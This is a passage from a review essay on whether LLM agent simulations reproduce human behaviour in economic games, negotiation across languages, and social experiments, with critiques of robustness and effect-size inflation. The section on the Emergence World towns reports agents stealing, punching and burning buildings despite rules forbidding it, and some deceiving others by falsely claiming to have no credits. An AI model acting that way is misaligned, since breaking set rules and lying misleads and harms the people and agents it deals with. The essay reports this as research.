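Their Western comparison, GPT-3.5 without a profile, has a similar problem. It rejected nearly every offer of half or less, whereas people in the pooled experiments described earlier rejected 16% of all offers.

### Could the profiles contain the answers?

Even a good match would be weak evidence if the field results were already in the model's training text or the agents' profiles. Accounts of these experiments are easy to find online. *The Ultimatum Game* (Traven, 2013) retold the Machiguenga study on a personal finance website, and GPT-3.5's training text may well include this or a similar account. The profiles could also contain the results, because they come from an open web search and González Bonorino and colleagues do not describe removing pages about the games.

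The agents can't simply have copied the published numbers, since they got most of them wrong. An agent that copied the Machiguenga results, for example, would have made low offers. Descriptions of a society could still have influenced the results indirectly. González Bonorino and colleagues describe the Machiguenga and Tsimané as cooperating mainly within the family. They use this to explain why people there made low offers, and again as evidence that their more self-interested agents are realistic. If the web pages make the same point, the agents may only be acting out an explanation that somebody wrote with the field results in mind.

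Researchers could test for this by removing every mention of the games from the profiles. They could also give an agent the Machiguenga profile under an invented name, which would show whether its behaviour depends on the description or on what the model already associates with the Machiguenga.

González Bonorino and colleagues propose simulating a society before anyone runs the experiment there, as a better test. They know of no such experiments with the Yanomami, so their results for that group could serve as a prediction. But it is hard to say what the prediction would be for the dictator game, because the agent refused nearly every way of dividing the money.

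### Emotional reactions to red tape

Survey scores and personas also had little success in Ni, Liu and colleagues' *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026). The paper tried to reproduce experiments from Germany, Hong Kong and Beijing, each with 120 to 150 participants, who learned that their payment would double. One group received the extra money immediately. The others heard that it would take at least 30 days and that they had to fill in their personal details again. Software then estimated each person's emotions from webcam footage of their face.

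Germans reacted most strongly to the red tape, mainly with anger, frustration and confusion. People in Beijing reacted more moderately, mainly with fear, surprise and anger. People in Hong Kong showed no clear reaction.

Ni and colleagues simulated 200 agents per region with each of four models. Default agents read the scenario in English and had no persona. Culture-aware agents had a job, a personality, political opinions and scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, and read the scenario in the language of the human experiment. All agents rated how likely they were to feel each emotion.

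To compare the top three emotions of people ($H$) and agents ($M$), the researchers divided the number of emotions on both lists by the number on either:

$$\frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}.$$

Three shared emotions give a score of 1, two give 0.5 and one gives 0.2. These are the averages over several runs:

| Model | Germany, default | Germany, culture-aware | Mainland China, default | Mainland China, culture-aware |
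|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 matched the German results almost perfectly without being told to answer as Germans. Neither came close to the Chinese results, even with a Chinese persona and a Chinese prompt, and no model placed fear among its top three emotions. Cultural prompting improved Gemini's match to the German results but made its match to the Chinese results much worse.

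The clearest improvement was GPT-5's in Hong Kong. Red tape reliably changed half of the default agents' emotions but only 12% of the culture-aware agents', which is closer to the flat human response. Gemini also improved, from 11% to zero. GPT-4o and Qwen got worse, rising from about 12% to 25%.

Ni and colleagues see a Western bias in these results. The default agents on two models did react like Germans, but almost anyone would name anger, frustration and confusion in a story about pointless paperwork, so the models may have produced a stock reaction that happened to fit the German data. The study also compared people's facial expressions with the agents' written ratings, and someone can look afraid or surprised for a moment and still describe the experience as annoying. Asking people in Beijing to fill in the same ratings would show how much of the mismatch comes from the method.

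The study has two further weaknesses. Its second measure is the share of emotions that red tape reliably changes. Ni and colleagues set the target for mainland China halfway between the models' own average results for Germany and Hong Kong, so a good score does not mean that the agents resembled Chinese people. They also print sample prompts in which the Hong Kong and Beijing personas have the same six Hofstede scores, to two decimal places, and the same opinion of the Beijing Winter Olympics. If the experiment used prompts like these, its Hong Kong agents differed from its Beijing agents only in speaking English.

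### One agent for a whole society

A cultural prompt can also flatten a group by giving all its members the same few traits. González Bonorino and colleagues print a conversation with an Aché agent that had said it preferred palm pith to guava. When they gave it a guava and offered to swap it for palm pith, the agent declined. They present this as an example of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. But the agent may have kept the guava because refusing a gift would be rude. It also mentioned its belief in sharing and generosity in three replies in a row, which few people would do in conversation.

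The field studies found differences within societies. Hadza players in the dictator game gave less in smaller camps, and the Tsimané's gifts varied significantly from village to village. The synthetic Hadza and Tsimané have no camps or villages, since each society has a single profile.

Asking an agent the same question 100 times measures the model's randomness, not the differences between people. The significance tests in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* show that GPT-3.5 responds differently to six profiles, but not that culture explains the difference. Responses to two profiles of the same society, written from different web pages, might differ just as much.

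Ni and colleagues varied their agents by drawing each one's Hofstede scores at random around the national average. However, they had to assume how widely people within a country differ, so the variety among the agents reflects that assumption.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, argue that prompts often can't make a safety-trained model represent a region or a minority adequately. They trained a separate agent for each of eight countries on examples based on the World Values Survey. The examples kept the proportions of the survey answers, so minority opinions stayed in the training data. If 30% of Iraqis had chosen an answer, about 30% of the Iraqi agent's examples for that question gave it.

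The trained agents came close to real respondents on a map of cultural values, but this is partly circular because the map uses questions from the survey used to train them. Hofstede's dimensions are a fairer test because they use a different questionnaire, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the agents also captured national differences on those. The agents' opinions may therefore be more realistic than those of prompted agents, but the comparison does not cover how they bargain or share money.

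### Agreement between regional agents

These eight agents were meant to find common ground. Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected 457 questions on which cultures disagree and had pairs of agents look for a consensus. When the American and Thai agents simply debated, the results drifted towards the values of English-speaking countries. The Western default may therefore return during a discussion even if the agents begin with different opinions. The drift could also have a less cultural cause, since agents in the moral debates described earlier often yielded to a partner that seldom changed its position.

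The alternative method scores each proposal on its similarity to the agent's own starting position, its similarity to the other agent's position and its novelty, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. The agents keep adding proposals until neither can improve its score. The resulting compromises were about equally far from the American and Thai starting positions.

That balance comes largely from the scoring rule, which gives equal weight to keeping one's own position and moving toward the other side's. The method may be useful for drafting text that treats two positions evenly. It is not evidence of what Thais and Americans would agree on, because no Thai or American judged the compromises.

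It is also unclear how acceptable the agents found them. The researchers report an acceptance score of 84% for the new method, compared with about 40% for debate and for a simpler method in which each agent revises its answer once. The score is based on how predictable each agent finds the other's text. But the printed formula divides the final gap between the agents by the initial gap, so a high score would mean they had barely moved closer. Either the formula contains a mistake or the new method did worse than the others.

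### Bargaining in English and Korean

Language can change how agents bargain even when their goals and the item for sale stay the same. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026), copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash played buyer and seller in 12 scenarios based on Craigslist advertisements. Each side had a private target price. The buyer was cooperative, headstrong or neutral, and the seller either needed cash quickly or did not. Eom and Khandwekar ran every combination three times in each of two languages, for 432 negotiations, and dropped two English ones that the program could not read, leaving 430.

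Agents reached a deal in 52.5% of negotiations in English and 77.3% in Korean. The difference depended on the buyer:

| Buyer | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

The buyers' opening offers were almost the same in both languages, but the sellers lowered their prices more in Korean. If a buyer hoped to pay $80 and a seller hoped to get $100, the average opening offers would differ by less than 50 cents between the languages. Over the negotiation, Korean-speaking sellers would lower their price by about $7 more than English-speaking ones, while Korean-speaking buyers would raise theirs by nearly $2 less.

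To compare prices across items as different as phones and houses, Eom and Khandwekar converted each agreed price $p$ to

$$z(p) = \frac{p - \text{buyer's target}}{\text{seller's target} - \text{buyer's target}}.$$

A deal at the buyer's target scores 0 and one at the seller's target scores 1. Deals averaged 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, or about $90 and $85 in the example.

These averages leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, and those differed between the two languages. They also give equal weight to all six combinations of buyer and seller, although one of the English combinations produced only four deals. Eom and Khandwekar therefore warn against concluding that Korean gets buyers better prices in general. But nearly all the cooperative buyers reached a deal in both languages, so their lower prices in Korean are not just a result of which negotiations succeeded. They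 paid 0.70 in Korean and 0.94 in English when the seller was in no hurry, and 0.43 and 0.75 when the seller needed cash.

Korean sellers also softened 11.7% of their rejections, counter-offers and similar moves with polite wording, compared with 3.6% for English sellers. Another model labelled these moves, and the researchers only spot-checked the labels. The politeness could have helped the two sides reach a deal, or it could have accompanied concessions the sellers were making anyway.

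The translation is another possible cause. Eom and Khandwekar translated everything, including the persona and the seller's need for cash, and the Korean wording may have been stronger or weaker. Those two parts can't explain the whole difference, because neutral buyers facing a seller in no hurry reached a deal 11% of the time in English and 50% in Korean, and their prompts contained neither. The English buyers usually treated their target as a hard limit and walked away. Perhaps the model treated the Korean phrase for "target price" as more flexible. Researchers could check this by trying several translations.

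A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, also reached more deals in Korean (48.6%, compared with 34.7%), though the confidence interval for this difference extends down to zero. The increase was similar for all three kinds of buyer, whereas with Gemini there was no increase for cooperative buyers. The effect of language on a given persona therefore depends on the model.

These results don't show how Koreans bargain, because no Korean people took part and the Korean-language negotiations used American advertisements, with American locations and prices in dollars. The buyer and seller agents always spoke the same language, so it is also impossible to tell which of them caused the change. Eom and Khandwekar suggest pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse. That would help explain the agents' behaviour, but supporting a claim about people would still require human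 English and Korean speakers to bargain over the same goods.

### Do other languages have the same effect?

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found partly the opposite pattern in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, using 4,320 games played by four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the ultimatum game, responders accepted 93% of the time in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. The drop to 88% in Hindi was not statistically significant. Proposers also opened with lower offers in Punjabi, averaging 38 units compared with 43 in English. When agents haggled over a price, they nearly always reached a deal in every language, and prices did not differ significantly.

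Switching from English to another language therefore has no single effect on whether agents agree. The studies differ in too many ways to show whether the language, the game or the model explains their different results. In Sinha and colleagues' haggling game, English-speaking agents already reached a deal 97% of the time, so another language had little room to raise the rate, as Korean did in another study.

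Sinha and colleagues kept the instructions in English and added: "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." This avoids some problems of translation, but "accordingly" could encourage the agent to act out a stereotype of the language's speakers. The researchers tested other wordings in the ultimatum game, including one in each language's own script. Punjabi proposers still made the lowest offers, so the effect is fairly robust for these models.

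In their third game, agents swapped two kinds of resources. They traded about 19 units in the Indian languages and 16 in English, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as richer exploration in a cooperative setting. This result is less informative than it seems, because they scored the game by adding up each player's resources, and a swap cannot change the combined total. The two players' average scores add up to 60 in every language. The extra trading created no value, so the game as scored was not really integrative.

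Other research measures how well agents play games in each language rather than how they behave. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English, German and Italian on three games that require two agents to coordinate or divide things. With reasoning on, GPT-5 averaged 95 out of 100 in English, 94 in German and 88 in Italian. Turning reasoning off lowered its score by 31 points on average, far more than changing the language did. The scores measure how good the outcomes are and whether agents follow the rules, so agents could score similarly in two languages even if they made concessions in very different ways.

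Hakimov and colleagues also checked which language the models reasoned in. Open-weight models nearly always replied in the language of the game but seldom reasoned in it. They reasoned in German only 6% of the time in German games and in Italian only 3% of the time in Italian games, mostly switching to English. Claude 4 reasoned in the language of the game 84% of the time. Researchers who hope that using German will make an agent think more like a German should first check that it isn't reasoning in English.

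Differences between languages can also be specific to one model. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) includes scores in 30 languages for Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players with different preferences divide a set of objects. GPT-5.4 scored at least 88 out of 100 in every language. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 40 in Slovenian to 97 in Dutch, and scored 90 in Irish but 42 in Spanish. Neither cultural distance from the United States nor the amount of available text would predict a score so much higher in Irish than in Spanish. A researcher who compared Spanish-speaking and Dutch-speaking agents using only Claude might mistake the gap for a cultural difference in bargaining, but GPT-5.4 scored 100 in both languages.

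## Do the results survive a change of prompt, model or payoff?

A finding about agents should stay the same when a researcher changes something irrelevant, such as the layout of a prompt, and should change when the payoffs do, but agents often fail both tests.

The way a prompt is written can by itself change a result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's persona was a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the persona was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph.

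A result can also be specific to one model. The same change of format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1 with DeepSeek V3.2, so testing DeepSeek alone would have suggested that the format doesn't matter.

Agents may also reproduce the results of experiments described in their training text. People often defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always paid more, even in the last round. Agents running on Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. Three of the ten models he could test this way defected in the last round without an incentive.

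### Where agents match people

Bin Tareaf's audit, SILICA, tests for all of these problems. It consists of 9,115 runs in which twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a game in which players request 11 to 20 points, and the naming game. In the repeated games, nearly every model played the standard version 30 times and each altered version 10 times.

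Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to compare agents with people. An equivalence test requires positive evidence that two averages are close, within a margin the researcher chooses in advance. An ordinary significance test doesn't provide that evidence, because it may find no difference simply because the experiment was too small. For public goods contributions, Bin Tareaf set the margin at 10 percentage points. People start by giving about half their endowment, so a model matches them only if the 90% confidence interval for its average lies between 40% and 60%.

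| Behaviour | Human benchmark | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% of endowment | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 15% of endowment | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game, offer | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game, gift | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 20% to 50% of choices | 0 of 12 |

(For the prisoner's dilemma, he only checked whether a model's average fell within the human range.)

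Agents often started the public goods game as people do, but their contributions rarely fell over the rounds as people's do. Contributions rose in seven of the eleven models, stayed the same in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which started at just 15% of the endowment. So no model both started and declined like people. A simple program that bases its contributions on what others give matched people much better, with contributions falling from 48% to 7% of the endowment.

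Even the first-round match may not mean much. Half the endowment is an obvious choice for a player who knows nothing about the others, and two of the eight matching models gave half with almost no variation between runs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two models cooperated in no more than 7% of choices and the other ten in at least 73%. The human range of 20% to 50% is arguably too narrow, since players in one of the ten-round experiments described earlier reached 66%. But all twelve models would still fall outside a range extended to 66%.

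### Punishment that lowers contributions

In SILICA's public goods game with punishment, each point an agent spent on punishing another removed three points from the target. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf uses as a benchmark, the option to punish raised contributions. Among agents, the option significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53% of the endowment.

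Contributions fell the most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from groups of people. But the correlation doesn't show whether punishment reduced contributions or agents punished more because contributions were falling.

The human and simulated groups also gave very different amounts without punishment. People give about 15% by the last round, so punishment has plenty of room to raise contributions. Eight of the eleven models already gave at least 78%, which made an increase as large as the human one nearly impossible, though it can't explain a large fall.

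### Changing the layout or the content

Bin Tareaf changed the prompts in two ways. Layout changes gave agents the same information in another form, such as a persona in a table or the two actions in the opposite order. Content changes added something new, such as a selfish persona, a moral description of the actions or an instruction to reason step by step. He compared each altered version with the standard one separately for each model.

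Layout changes significantly shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and content changes did so in 56 of 111. The shifts from content changes aren't necessarily a bad sign, because an agent with a selfish persona ought to behave differently. The layout figure could be an underestimate, since ten runs of each altered version may be too few to detect a small shift.

Some layout effects were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. In the naming game, 90% of Phi-3 populations formed a convention when the persona was written as a sentence, but none did when it was written as a table. Randomising the order of the actions would keep the order from favouring one action overall, but the agents would still be responding partly to the order rather than the payoffs.

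Content changes that researchers consider neutral can also alter the results. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. Llama 3.1 populations never formed a convention in the standard naming game but always did with a selfish persona, so a null result can depend on the prompt as much as a positive one can.

It is hard to predict which details will matter. Ye and colleagues found that moral language in the instructions generally raised GPT-5.2's cooperation, but changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds mostly shifted it by less than 10 points. The large effects they found also show that sensitivity to layout isn't limited to small models like those in SILICA.

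### The same society on different models

A newer or larger model from the same developer may behave differently. In SILICA, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma choices, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of about the same size, always cooperated. Larger models do not consistently behave more like people. In a game where players request 11 to 20 points, the smallest Qwen3 model's requests would have to shift by an average of 5.7 points to match the human distribution, compared with 0.6 for the largest model. But in the last round of the public goods game, the smallest model gave everything and the largest gave nothing, while people gave 15%.

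The most dramatic differences come from a set of simulated towns built by the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe five towns with ten agents each. The towns had identical roles, rules and starting resources, but ran on different models. Agents could talk, work, publish, propose laws and vote. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited this. They died if they ran out of energy. These are the results after 15 days, as given in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's first report:

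| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

Each row describes a single run. Emergence AI says it ran every set-up several times with broadly the same results, but it doesn't say how many times or give figures for the other runs. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model and ran it three times under identical rules, counting between 0 and 33 crimes in each run. The original counts are also uncertain. The company's report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

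The differences between the towns are still too large to dismiss, but they are hard to interpret. The prompts prohibited violence as criminal, but they also listed punching among the ways to gain influence, which agents needed. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. The crime figures may therefore reflect how each model handles contradictory instructions rather than how aggressive it is in general.

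How the towns compare also depends on what the researchers count. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed cases of deception, mainly agents who begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. A model's behavior can also change with the other models in its town. In the Grok-only town, 4.6% of actions were crimes, compared with 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues note that they used cheaper models, not each company's best, and they decline to rank the models from these results.

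### Following the payoffs or repeating the experiment

A researcher can test whether an agent is calculating or remembering by changing a familiar game so that the well-known behaviour is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. The responder should therefore reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it.

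In the ordinary game, people tend to reject offers below about a third of the sum. An agent that repeats this pattern would refuse 30 points but accept 33 or 37, even though it would now get more points by refusing. Offers in this narrow range are therefore the most informative, but seven of nine models never proposed one when they made their own offers. Bin Tareaf solved this by giving every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

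The table shows how four sorts of responder would react when a rejection pays 40:

| Responder | Offer of 20 | Offer of 33 | Offer of 37 | Offer of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the payoffs | Rejects, gets 40 | Rejects, gets 40 | Rejects, gets 40 | Accepts, gets 45 |
| Repeats the human pattern | Rejects, gets 40 | Accepts, gets 33 | Accepts, gets 37 | Accepts, gets 45 |
| Unresponsive, accepts everything | Accepts, gets 20 | Accepts, gets 33 | Accepts, gets 37 | Accepts, gets 45 |
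| Unresponsive, rejects everything | Rejects, gets 40 | Rejects, gets 40 | Rejects, gets 40 | Rejects, gets 40 |

At offers of 33 and 37, an agent that accepts everything responds the same way as one that has memorised the human pattern, and an agent that rejects everything responds the same way as one that follows the payoffs. The low and high offers distinguish the agents in each pair, but an overall rejection rate would not, which is a problem for any study that reports only averages.

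Only R1-Distill followed the payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Of the others, two moved their cut-off in the right direction, two moved it in the wrong direction, three did not move it, and two rejected offers too erratically to have a cut-off.

The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, but there is reason to doubt it. Qwen3-32B had no cut-off in the ordinary game, where memorised human behaviour should have been most obvious. It began to reject low offers only when rejecting them paid, so it may have responded to the new incentive, but too weakly. Qwen3-14B rejected offers up to 33, only one step higher on the list of offers, and Bin Tareaf counts that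 as a partial response to the payoffs. The final-round defections in the altered prisoner's dilemma are better evidence of memorisation, since a weak response to the incentive would not explain why they came at the end.

One person designed, ran and analysed the audit, without an independent analyst. The models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so their failures may not carry over to leading models. R1-Distill was the only one trained to reason, and it completed only part of the audit. The Qwen3 models can reason before they answer, but Bin Tareaf turned this off. Some might have found the right cut-off with reasoning on, and running them both ways would be a simple test.

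### Do agents guess what a study is for?

Volunteers sometimes change their behaviour because they have worked out what the experimenter hopes to find. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) investigates whether agents could do the same. Its latest version, from September 2026, reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers.

Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the simulations' instructions and tried to identify what each simulation was meant to test. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall, including about 95% for ultimatum and dictator games and 54% for negotiations. Older models succeeded in 50.8% of cases in a pilot study, which suggests that the problem of models recognizing the experiment is growing, though the pilot covered only 39 papers.

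SILICA's recognition test suggested that a model that can identify a study when asked may still not act on that knowledge. The 65.2% therefore measures how often agents could guess the purpose, not how often guessing changed the result.

The same six models also judged whether the instructions pushed agents towards a particular outcome, and on average they flagged 50.6%. This figure is much less reliable, because Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged about 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%. Their agreement with human judges was only moderate, and they often flagged personality traits that the humans considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

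Researchers found stronger evidence by rerunning five published experiments. In one, agents passed fake news to each other, and their prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. A gap of 16 points remained when the researchers reworded the prompts, so the effect did not depend only on the original wording.

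Another experiment tested the theory that a friend of a friend becomes a friend, and so does an enemy of an enemy. In the original version, agents saw a list of who liked whom, and 61% of groups of three ended up in a pattern that fits the theory. In a rerun where agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, this fell to 34%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes most of the fall to agents no longer recognising the theory. But hiding the list also removed information they needed to follow the pattern, so the rerun can't show that recognition was the cause.

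Not every result disappeared. In a simulation of how friendship networks grow, a few agents still became far more popular than the rest after the researchers stopped showing agents how many friends the others had. The researchers chose these five experiments partly for their visible flaws, so the reruns don't show what share of published findings would fail.

### How much checking does a claim need?

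Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A researcher who only wants to suggest a hypothesis should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model. Explaining why something happens requires more, such as varying the personas, the agents' memory and the rules for who meets whom. Claims about policy need the most thorough checks, because people may act on them.

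They do not expect a result to survive every change. In another of their simulations, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. When the network started with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks also differ in this way, so the change helps show which networks a claim about echo chambers applies to. If using bullet points in a persona had produced the same shift, that would have been a reason to distrust the result.

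Bin Tareaf grades findings on a similar scale, from exploratory to robust to transferable. Only the formation of conventions counted as robust, and no finding counted as transferable, which also requires a match with human data.

One objection is that every research method is sensitive to researchers' choices. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for this. A more serious objection is that agents are not people, so even robust simulation results are not evidence about people. Ye and colleagues reply that a result that passes their checks deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though less than an experiment on people. This seems right, but models trained on similar text can share the same mistake, and a result that depends on that mistake would still hold when the model is changed.

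Testing every detail on several models would take more computing than small research groups have. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the changes most likely to undermine the particular claim, and reporting what remains untested. Well-chosen checks can take little computing. For example, shuffling the list of names took only a few hours of computing and overturned Bin Tareaf's first explanation of how his agents formed conventions.

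## When can a finding about agents be carried over to people?

A result that holds across prompts and models is still a result about agents. To apply it to people, a researcher needs evidence that people behave in the same way. Agents could match people in the direction of their response to a change, its size, how much it varies between individuals, or the process that produces it. Bin Tareaf graded none of SILICA's findings as transferable, but researchers who required a weaker match, or who studied opinions instead of games, have had more success.

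### How far researchers trust simulations

Anthis and colleagues think simulations are promising and that researchers can solve the problems with them. The problems they list are sameness, the tendency to please users, inaccuracy about particular groups, poor performance in unfamiliar situations, and "alienness", which means matching human behaviour by non-human means. Their remedies include giving the model far more detail about a person and training it on social science data. They also suggest asking the model to predict behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing a role. For now they recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false positives.

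In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that simulations should be limited to explaining social patterns, not used to copy a society in detail. They cite Thomas Schelling's segregation model, which used a few simple rules to show how neighbourhoods can divide, without reproducing any real town. If agents vary less than people do, Wu and colleagues would restrict claims to the general pattern of a group's behaviour.

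Taillandier and colleagues limit how simulations should be used by ranking four purposes. They see the most value in educational games and role-play, where a character mainly has to be believable. Exploring hypotheses comes second, explaining causes third, and precise forecasting last, as the least defensible (the first section discusses these three uses). For explanations, they require that the language model explain more than a simple rule would in its place. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has properly checked them.

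Critics object that agents lack something that produces human behaviour. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that agents lack structured beliefs. An agent may support a surveillance policy without holding any beliefs that lead to that support. Asked "What if the community ran the programme?", it often rephrases its old opinion instead of working out what the change affects. Li and colleagues accept that people also contradict themselves and invent reasons afterwards, but argue that human contradictions arise from memories, values and ideas about causes, which a researcher can trace.

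*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that simulations made only of agents leave out the social setting. The same people can behave very differently under another voting rule, pricing system or recommendation algorithm. Many policies work by changing what people see, pay or risk. If agents only exchange messages, a researcher may have no way to represent such a policy except by describing it in the prompt.

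These positions differ more about the future than about present practice. Even Anthis and colleagues currently recommend only cautious, exploratory use. They expect better models to allow wider use, but a more capable model would not by itself supply the institutions that Li and Tao find missing.

### Right direction, wrong size

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran public goods games with GPT-4o mini agents and compared the results with earlier experiments on people. In those experiments, people gave more when the game's name encouraged cooperation and when others could see their contributions. When players started with unequal amounts, the richest gave much less than equally rich players did in equal groups. The agents' contributions changed in the same direction in all three cases, but often by more than people's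 did.

Three correct directions are modest evidence, since three random guesses of "more" or "less" would all be right one time in eight. Sreedhar and colleagues also tried two forms of priming, in which agents saw hints of cooperation or competition before play. Both had been tested on people, but only in other games. The agents responded as expected, which they take as a sign that the agents were not just echoing published results. But there was no human result for this game to compare with, and the agents could have learned from ordinary text that talk of cooperation encourages cooperation. Agents can also get the direction wrong. In SILICA, having the option to punish reduced contributions in several models, though it increased them among people.

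In a much larger test, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. Each participant in these experiments reads a short scenario and responds to it. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reports replication rates of 73% to 81% for main effects but only 46% to 63% for interaction effects, in which the influence of one factor depends on another. Many claims about social life are interaction effects, such as the claim that punishment helps only in groups whose members trust each other.

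The simulated effects were also inflated. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats simulation as an econometric problem, cites the same study as evidence that models produce more false positives than people do.

An effect measured in agents can be too large simply because agents vary less than people do. Researchers often measure an effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Suppose a message raises average donations by 5 points among both people and agents. If donations have a standard deviation of 20 points among people and 5 among agents, d is 0.25 for people and 1 for agents, four times as large even though the average rose by the same amount.

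A high correlation between simulated and human effects does not rule out this problem, because the correlation would be 1 even if every simulated effect were five times too large. The study of 70 American survey experiments mentioned in the first section has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper, reports a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects. Sreedhar and colleagues give the correlation for unpublished experiments as 0.90, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

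*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then answered as each person, with the transcript in its prompt. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds participants' survey answers to some prompts. Across five experiments, the effects among agents given both the transcript and the survey answers correlated at 0.92 with those among people, but were typically 4.9 times as large. Among agents given only demographic details, they were 8.2 times as large.

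Both figures rest on only five experiments, but inflation on this scale would matter in practice. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned for an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

### When the average is right but the group is wrong

Wu and colleagues use the term "average persona" for agents' tendency to behave alike. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 and people both chose 33, 50 and 66 most often, but GPT-4 chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared agents with real data, but fewer than half measured how much the agents' behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variety than among people.

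Variety among its members can determine what a group does. Imagine 100 people deciding whether to join a protest. One will go alone, another will join if one person is already there, a third if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up protesting. If they were replaced with agents that each want to see 50 others there first, the average requirement would be almost the same, but nobody would go first, so there would be no protest. Models of this kind, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced, are among Wu and colleagues' examples of how individual decisions shape collective behaviour. Some questions can be studied with less variety. In Schelling's model, neighbourhoods divide even when all the residents have the same preferences.

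Richer personas restore some of the missing variety. On survey questions, the standard deviation among Park and colleagues' agents based on demographics was 70% of that among people. Using interviews and survey answers together raised it to 87%. But these better-informed agents' attitudes still tracked political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among people.

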